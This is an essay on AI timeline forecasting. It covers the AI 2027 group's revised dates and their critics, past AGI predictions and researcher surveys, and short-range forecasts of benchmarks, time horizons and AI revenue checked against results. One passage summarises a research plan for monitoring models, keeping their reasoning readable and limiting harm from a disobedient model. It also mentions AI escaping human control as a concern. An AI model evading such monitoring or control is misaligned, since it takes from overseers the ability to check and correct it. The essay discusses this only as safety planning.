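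The new model failed badly here. In August even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. The group had pushed its dates back by years in December 2025, largely because it expected smaller speed-ups, so it had toned down the part of the old model that came closest to what METR found. Lifland had also been glad in August that he had forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, later than the original model's date of December 2028. By November both dates looked too late to him.

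*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticizes the revision, arguing that METR studied only whether AI is automating AI research. People who expect AGI later usually accept that this could happen soon. They doubt that automating AI research would quickly lead to AI that is better than experts at everything, because that may require data from many other kinds of work, which takes time to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on whether it would.

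Tadepalli also thinks the group attributed too much of the speed-up to AI. METR didn't rule out that more computing power for experiments explained part of it, and a company would naturally give more computing power to researchers who had become more productive. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, well below the staff's own estimate, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the typical answer was 40%, which implies that they were working only about 1.3 times as fast.

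That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to keep its latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, so the answers exclude the gains they already had from GPT-5.2. The answers also describe a different company. Tadepalli's point about general ability is harder to answer, and it applies to the last step of *AI 2027* as much as to the new forecast.

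Others ended up in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a bit less than 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who is known for expecting AGI late, put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo's figure for that period had been about 28% in March.

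### What people did about it

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, announced in March 2025 that it would focus on helping people work on the transition to AGI. It kept its older advice on other causes online but planned to put most of its new effort into AI. The announcement came about two weeks before *AI 2027* was published, so the story can't have caused it. But 80,000 Hours later made a video about the story, and the video got millions of views.

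80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and shorter timelines mainly made it less willing to work on other problems. One of its founders, Benjamin Todd, argued that the computing power and research staff behind AI's progress could not keep growing at the same rate much beyond 2030, so AGI would probably either arrive by about then or take much longer. On that view, an organisation can reasonably concentrate on the next five years even if it thinks AGI will probably come later, because the chance in any single year is highest early on. This focus leaves less help for people who wanted a career in global health or animal welfare, and nobody can easily measure how much good their careers would have done.

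In August 2025 *Forbes* described students who had made the same bet, leaving Harvard and MIT to work on AI safety partly because they feared that AGI would arrive before they graduated. Students can reverse that decision if their university will take them back, but the forecasts have changed too fast to be much help in making it. Someone who started a two-year master's degree in September 2026 would finish in mid-2028. Under Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, that student had roughly an 80% chance of finishing before AGI. Two months into the course, his group gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving at least six months before graduation.

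Researchers have also written plans for AGI within about three years. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, one of the critics of Cotra's biological anchors, published a plan for the possibility that AI could replace a leading company's best researchers by 2027. He assumed that governments would do little and that alignment would see no great breakthrough, which ruled out anything like MIRI's attempt to find new foundations for AI. His main priorities included keeping models' written reasoning honest and readable, monitoring what models do, limiting the harm a disobedient model could cause, and protecting models from theft. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly urged developers to preserve readable reasoning. Many of them had already been working on it, so it is hard to say how much Hobbhahn's plan contributed.

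Most of this work would be useful even if AGI came in 2035, as long as AI still reasoned in words. If developers switched to systems that didn't, much of the research on reading AI's reasoning would be wasted. Such a switch is less of a worry over three years than over ten.

The AI Futures Project has moved from forecasting towards policy. It published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for a slower approach to AI, in July 2026 and ideas for American regulation in August, delaying a forecast update to do so. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The attention *AI 2027* brought him probably helped him get that hearing, though there is no sign yet that it has changed a law.

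### The risk of a quiet 2027

Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's essay, expects that if 2027 passes without superintelligence, people will write off AI 2027's authors and perhaps everyone worried about AI. Newspapers had often reported the year as a firm prediction. Ord also suspects that people working on AI safety already bet too heavily on early arrival. If so, many of them would lose credibility at the same time, with possibly years of work left to do.

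The damage is still hypothetical, but the November revision has made it more likely. Before the revision, the forecasters could truthfully say they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. They now say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive that year, so if it doesn't, that would count against them as well as against the newspapers. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but they are asking companies to slow it down. If companies agree to pause, the forecast can't be fairly tested, and the forecasters may find it hard to convince anyone that the danger was real.

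## Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive

The founders of MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI were unusual because they acted on their timelines. Many others have predicted when human-level AI would arrive without risking much on the prediction. Alan Turing, one of the first, expected in 1950 that by 2000 computers would pass for human about 30% of the time. Journalists, philosophers and computer scientists have made many more predictions since, and thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys on the question.

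### Early optimism and its reputation

Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how extreme it was. For Open Philanthropy, he had read histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of famous predictions to test a familiar story, in which the field's founders promised human-level machines within a few years, failed, and set a pattern that the field has repeated ever since.

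In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, a journalist attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, the often-repeated prediction that AI would match an ordinary person within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The journalist made other mistakes, calling Turing "Ronald" and imagining a Stanford robot roaming the moon for months, though the actual robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving, so he may not have meant human-level AI.

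Other predictions were as wrong as their reputation suggests. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected intelligent machines to set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting a machine far more intelligent than any person for around 1994, give or take ten years. Each date was 16 to 24 years away when he gave it.

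A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on or near machine intelligence gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. Asked when computers would reach the level of an adult human, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later. Only about a quarter were anywhere near as optimistic as the famous quotations suggest. No such computer existed by 2022, so the largest group was right and nearly three in five respondents were too early.

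Researchers grew more careful after the early failures. A later search found only three published predictions of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating the growth of computing power. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn one another that expectations were too high. The claim that predictions of human-level AI were repeatedly over-optimistic therefore rests mainly on one period of less than twenty years.

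### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tried to measure the record of AI predictions as a whole. Two researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had collected 257 predictions made since 1950 from the literature, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year with a 50% chance if the person gave one, and the median if the prediction came from a group. If someone dated only superintelligence, or AI somewhat below human level, he used that date unchanged.

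Experts made 62 of the 95 predictions, and 21 of those (34%) predicted that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later. Non-experts made the other 33, and 13 of those (39%) fell in the same range. Two experts' predictions were commonly fifty years apart. By 2012, 15 predictions had failed, and their timelines had been about as long as the others'.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the person's expected death.

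Armstrong and Sotala blamed the forecasters' poor record on the nature of the task. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, which doesn't happen with AGI. Armstrong and Sotala also thought people could predict steady work much better than new insights. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. If AGI mostly needs more computing power and steady improvement, its date may be easier to predict than they feared. They accepted this in principle, but complained that forecasters who relied on computing trends seldom showed that no new insight was necessary.

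Muehlhauser noticed in a later version of the collection that about 70% of its individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Someone searching in other circles might have found quite different dates, so the cluster at around 20 years is weaker evidence about human psychology.

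Credentials didn't predict who would be right in the best-known early dispute about AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's later attack on AI. The conference's organisers should have been more reliable by any reasonable measure, but they were very wrong and Dreyfus was largely right. Muehlhauser also admired Dreyfus's 1965 report, though he wasn't sure it would have persuaded him at the time.

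### What AI researchers expect

Early surveys often reached people who were already enthusiastic about AGI. Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of the 170 respondents to a survey from 2012 and 2013 came from an AGI conference, and only 29 were among the most cited AI researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues instead contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and didn't mention the subject in the invitation. As *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022, and again in 2023 with four more journals and conferences.

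| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | 10% chance of AI doing every task | 50% chance of AI doing every task | 50% chance of AI doing every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each person gave three estimates, for example the years by which they thought AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates in the table are the years when the average curve reaches 10% or 50%.

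The question about tasks was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the question about jobs was when machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents were to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. In all three surveys the two dates are more than sixty years apart, although they should be close together because a job is made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before answering the question about jobs, people had to date the automation of four particular occupations and then think of one that would be among the last to go, which may have made automating every occupation seem harder. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

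Smaller changes of wording also mattered. Some people named a year for each probability, while others gave a probability for each of several years.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, naming years | 17 |
| Every task, giving probabilities | 34 |
| Every task, both versions combined | 24 |
| Human level in the respondent's own field, projected from progress so far | 19 |
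| Every job | 93 |

In 2023, the two versions of the task question gave dates of 2040 and 2057, which are further apart than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift is still real, because both surveys used both versions and even the later 2023 date was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast. But the combined 2023 forecast of 2047, if quoted as what AI researchers believe, would have been 2040 or 2057 had the survey used only one version.

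Few of these researchers are forecasting specialists. Only 7.6% of those in the later surveys said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. If knowledge of AI determined the answers, one would expect them to vary with seniority and citations rather than with where people had studied.

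In a July 2025 comment on AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports later forecasts from a smaller panel. It defines AGI as AI that, in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional at about the 90th percentile, for at most five times the cost of a person. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance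 that it doesn't happen this century moves the overall median to about 2057. The panel's superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner, with a median of 2047 under the same assumption.

Those dates are surprisingly late for people who had watched AI improve for three more years. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a much earlier median, 2030, for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The date can evidently shift by about twenty years depending on who is asked. The respondents in this survey had chosen to forecast AI progress in 2025, and people who sign up for that probably follow AI closely and already expect a lot from it.

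### How long timelines became short

The largest change has been on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts and revise them at any time. According to a graph that Forethought reproduces, Metaculus users' average estimate for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. Allowing for the five years that passed, the predicted date moved about 40 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues found the fall even on a question that requires skill in robotics, so people adopting an easier definition doesn't fully explain it.

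The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that before ChatGPT a short timeline meant 10 to 20 years, which was a reason to start preparing. A long one meant that there would be no sign of AGI within 30 years, and that it might not come this century at all. Now a short timeline means less than five years, and many people known for long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which would once have counted as short. Ege Erdil, who has one of the longest timelines among active forecasters, has given 2045 as his median for the automation of all remote work.

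In debates about what to do, someone who says "timelines are long, so there's no hurry" may be repeating a conclusion from when "long" meant 2060.

### A detailed case for late arrival

Surveys rarely show why people expect human-level AI to arrive late. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) explained their reasons in full in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they wrote for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Neither author is dismissive of AI, as Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI.

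The forecast uses demanding criteria. By 2043, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and companies must have deployed it at scale. A highly capable AI wouldn't count if it cost more than that or could only do work on a computer.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the chances of ten steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. It gives 60% to inventing the algorithms, 40% to finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do, 16% to running it cheaply enough, 60% to making good, cheap robots and 46% to building enough chips and power plants. The other five figures are the chances that each of these does not delay AGI past 2043: regulation (70%), caution prompted by AI itself (90%), wars (70%), pandemics (90%) and depressions (95%). The product of all ten is 0.4%.

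Multiplying ten probabilities almost inevitably gives a small number, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit. Ten steps at 90% each come to only 35%, and at 80% each to 11%, so slight pessimism about each step makes the overall estimate very pessimistic. The method also fails if there are other routes to the goal, or if success at one step makes the next much easier and the estimates don't account for this. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided both mistakes. For instance, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than the world does today, but would also face a higher risk of war. They doubted, however, that AI would greatly speed up progress in chips.

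The software steps look much more likely than they did in 2023, now that Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. METR's evidence from Anthropic supports the first step more than the second, because it covers well-specified tasks, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were worried about skills that people learn over years from slow feedback.

Their lowest estimate, for running costs, depends on how much computation AGI needs. They guessed that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, while Cotra's model for Open Philanthropy had used about 10¹⁵. A leading Nvidia chip from 2022 performs roughly 10¹⁵, so by their figure a single artificial worker would need at least 100,000 of them. They allowed that the true requirement could be 10,000 times lower or higher. Since nobody runs a coding agent on 100,000 chips, the evidence so far favours the low end of that range,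 at least for work on a computer.

| Change to the paper's estimates | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Both software steps are certain | 1.7% |
| Low running cost is also certain | 10% |
| Physical work no longer counts, so robots aren't needed | 17% |
| Enough chips and power are also certain | 38% |

Even if the software and cost problems are considered almost solved, the remaining estimates give only a 10% chance. Robots and factories account for much of the remaining doubt, and faster progress in language models is only indirect evidence about either. The risks of war, pandemic and depression can't be judged yet, with 17 years left. Regulation may have become a more likely cause of delay, now that the head of Anthropic is asking for a slowdown.

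The paper conflicts with forecasts like Kokotajlo's less than its title suggests. If AI did every office job in 2029 but robots stayed clumsy until 2045, Kokotajlo, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would all have been about right. For someone worried about AI escaping human control, the earlier date would probably matter more.

### Scoring forecasts before AI arrives

Until human-level AI arrives, predictions of its date can only be proven wrong. A 1970 prediction that it would arrive in 1990 has failed, but a prediction of 2100 from the same year can't be judged yet. A list of failed predictions will therefore always make forecasters look too optimistic. The 1972 survey is more useful because it also recorded the cautious answers. Recent dates are harder to judge because some people argue that AGI is already here.

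Inconsistent forecasts can be faulted before the predicted dates arrive. If the questions about tasks and jobs describe nearly the same event, then 2047 and 2116 can't both be good estimates of when it will happen. Surveying the same people again also helps, because a change in the average may only reflect a change in who replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) was apparently the first study to do this with AI researchers, using a 2019 survey of people who had also answered in 2016. Researchers first contacted in 2019 gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

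Revisions to forecasts offer a way to test the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. The joke fits Good's forecasts fairly well, and about a third of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected. It doesn't fit the surveys, where the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then 24. The expected date stayed at about 2060 from 2016 to 2022 and then moved much earlier, whereas a constant wait would have made it a year later every year.

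A forecast that always puts human-level AI 20 years away isn't necessarily mistaken. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't already, will always have a median forecast of 20 years. But after 60 years without AI, that person should start to doubt the 3.4% figure, because it implied only a one-in-eight chance of waiting that long.

The opposite complaint, that forecasts which keep getting shorter must be wrong, has some merit. A forecaster who expects to assign a higher probability to human-level AI by 2040 next year should raise it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests a slow reaction to news. The surveyed researchers seem to have reacted slowly. Their forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 came out in 2020, and then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included ChatGPT's release. If the evidence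 in 2023 justified such a large change, they probably should have made part of it sooner.

But a sensible forecaster can also move their date earlier several times in a row. If their median is 2060 and human-level AI will arrive in 2035, the date has to move earlier at some point. Some forecasts have also moved in both directions. The researchers' date for automating every job moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. In 2025 the *AI 2027* group moved its dates later, and then moved them earlier again in *Q1 2026 timelines update*.

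AI has advanced faster than most forecasts predicted, which is evidence against some sceptics' suspicion that forecasters are copying one another's excitement. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much too little progress, and AI experts somewhat too little. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies had expected too much, and what they promised in six months typically took six to 18 months. The agreement between surveys, forecasting sites and models is a weaker reply to the sceptics. Sarma and colleagues treat it as a stronger signal than any one of the three, which slightly overstates its value because the people behind them read the same news and often the same blogs.

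So the earlier dates were at least partly a correction. It is harder to tell from short-range results whether they are now too early or still too late. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how much work will remain after AI passes the tests.

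## Forecasts of specific capabilities, checked against results

Many short-range forecasts about AI are easier to check than predictions of AGI because their deadlines have passed. Since 2021, several groups have asked people to estimate the probability of specific results, such as an AI reaching a certain test score or winning a gold medal, and compared the estimates with what happened.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

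| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% for all ten | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens | 0.16 |
| Cara | 100% for Ben's likely five and 0% for the rest | 0.20 |

Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, which means events happen as often as their probabilities imply. Ben scores better because he can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Cara can tell them apart as well as Ben can, but she scores worse than he does because she is overconfident.

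For quantities such as test scores, a calibrated person's 80% intervals contain the true value four times out of five.

### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whom Karnofsky had consulted in 2016, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. They predicted the best score any AI would reach by the end of June in each of the next four years.

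| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: exam questions from many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score had been 6.9% in 2021, and the forecasters hadn't expected 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress.

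The forecasting error on MATH looks so large partly because of timing. The highest score was still about 7% until Google published a model called Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. A day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But Steinhardt had also paid a group with a strong track record to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50%.

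Forecasters did better the following year, when the records reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the predictions he had published in July 2022, and both results were well within his range. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters had an extra month, and Steinhardt had publicly called their MMLU forecast too low, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. One contest participant later mentioned skipping the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did, so some results that surprise outside forecasters are already known inside the companies.

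The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to results that AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
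| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But all four depended on language models getting better at reasoning, so the forecasters made something closer to one big mistake than four separate ones.

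The same people overestimated green technology, so they can't simply have been sceptical of all new technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat that rule.

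By 2025 the benchmark forecasts were much better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict scores for the end of that year, and Epoch AI analysed their answers.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
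| Cybench: cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. The minority of forecasters who gave 80% intervals were fairly well calibrated on these questions, as between 70% and 87% of their intervals contained the result.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, but partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. People who answered before the announcement forecast scores about 30% below the final result, and those who answered afterwards forecast scores about 10% above it.

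### Mathematics

Forecasters have underestimated AI in mathematics more consistently than in any other subject. When Steinhardt's group released MATH in 2021, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because models had no hope of solving the problems. Forecasters may have assumed that what is hard for people would also be hard for AI.

The olympiad forecast also shows a weakness of the Brier score. The experts' 8.6% scores 0.84 on that question and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95, a seemingly small difference, although a winning bet of the same size would have paid almost four times as much at the superforecasters' odds as at the experts' odds.

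In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published a set of predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in that year's olympiad, but only a 20% chance that it would write, from scratch, a paper that a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could accept. In July several AI systems got perfect scores at the olympiad. By mid-August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples checked by software. Cotra judged her prediction about the paper "beaten in spirit", though some readers doubted that an AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November went well beyond anything she had asked about.

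Others had been just as cautious in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection, quotes OpenAI as expecting AI that could make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It also records a bet by the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that within five years AI would write number theory papers, at $100,000 or less each, that were good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. The bet paid three to one, so it was worth taking for anyone who put the chance above 25%. AI seems to have reached the required quality about four years early, although the cost is harder to check.

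In 2024 one optimist, Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize, in 2025. None did. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so McLau's date was less than a year early, but the forecast still scores badly because the usual scoring ignores how narrowly a forecast misses its deadline.

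### Whole tasks

Most of the benchmarks consist of short questions with clear answers. In a 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked AI researchers about whole tasks. The median forecast was 2026 for AI to write a high-school essay and 2027 for it to drive a truck. ChatGPT could write a decent school essay in late 2022.

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), researchers surveyed in mid-2022 thought AI was still years away from writing a high-school history essay, or answering easily googled questions better than an expert. ChatGPT came out a few months later. GPT-3 had already been available for two years, so the respondents misjudged capabilities close to ones they could have tested themselves.

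In the 2023 survey, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch. By February 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, both harder than a website. This is weaker evidence of an error, because about half of events should happen before a well-calibrated forecaster's median date.

Cotra's January predictions included ten tasks in five areas. In each area she chose an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She rescored them on Planned Obsolescence in mid-August.

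| Area | Task given 80% | In August | Task given 20% | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film fit for a festival | Not done |
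| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a very good text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest olympiad problem | Done | Write a publishable paper | Done in spirit |

Cotra thought that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But if AI manages one more of the easier tasks and no more of the harder ones by the end of December, it will have achieved four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, exactly as her probabilities implied. With only ten yes-or-no questions, a forecaster can look perfectly calibrated even if she underestimated the pace of progress.

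The grades involve some judgment. Cotra relied heavily on two AI models for help, and they gave different answers about the party. She also noted that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI too. The wedding is the task least like a benchmark, because it would take months of dealing with caterers and changing plans. She expected agents' poor reliability and judgment to hold them back.

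### Time horizons

METR calculates an AI's time horizon by fitting a curve to the AI's successes and failures on software tasks of different lengths, then finding the length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

When Cotra made her predictions, the record was 4 hours 49 minutes, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. She now guessed over 100 hours by the end of the year.

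By then the measurements had become very imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours to test it on. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

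On 20 November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that is at the top of Cotra's January range and far below the 100 hours she guessed in March. Her January forecast, which she gave up on after seven weeks, may turn out closer than her March one, though the comparison is rough because the update used new tasks.

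Most other forecasts of time horizons were too low. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt expected models to reach a horizon of two working weeks around the start of 2028. At the latest growth rate reported by METR, they would reach it by about March 2027.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the stricter 80% time horizon. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos.

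The same experts thought AI had an even chance of reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. Mythos's 80% horizon was at most about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If newer models have a similar ratio, one with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of up to about eight hours, so AI may already be close to what the experts expected in 2030.

The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the lower range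 in about 2023 and 2024, so the growth in their horizons then probably overstated how much they improved.

AI also does worse on ordinary work than its horizon might suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though two led Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

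### Revenue, danger and public concern

The AI Digest survey also covered AI companies' revenue. The median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% intervals contained the true figure, the worst result in the survey.

The forecasts were too low partly because their starting figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies were probably earning about $6.4 billion by that December. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have been too low even from the higher figure, since tripling it gives only $19.2 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey, also guessed too low, predicting about $17 billion.

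Three other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to prove much. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give beginners meaningful help with such weapons. They also had to guess how willing OpenAI would be to admit a higher risk.

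Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Some had thought that job losses and safety fears would make technology a leading issue within the year.

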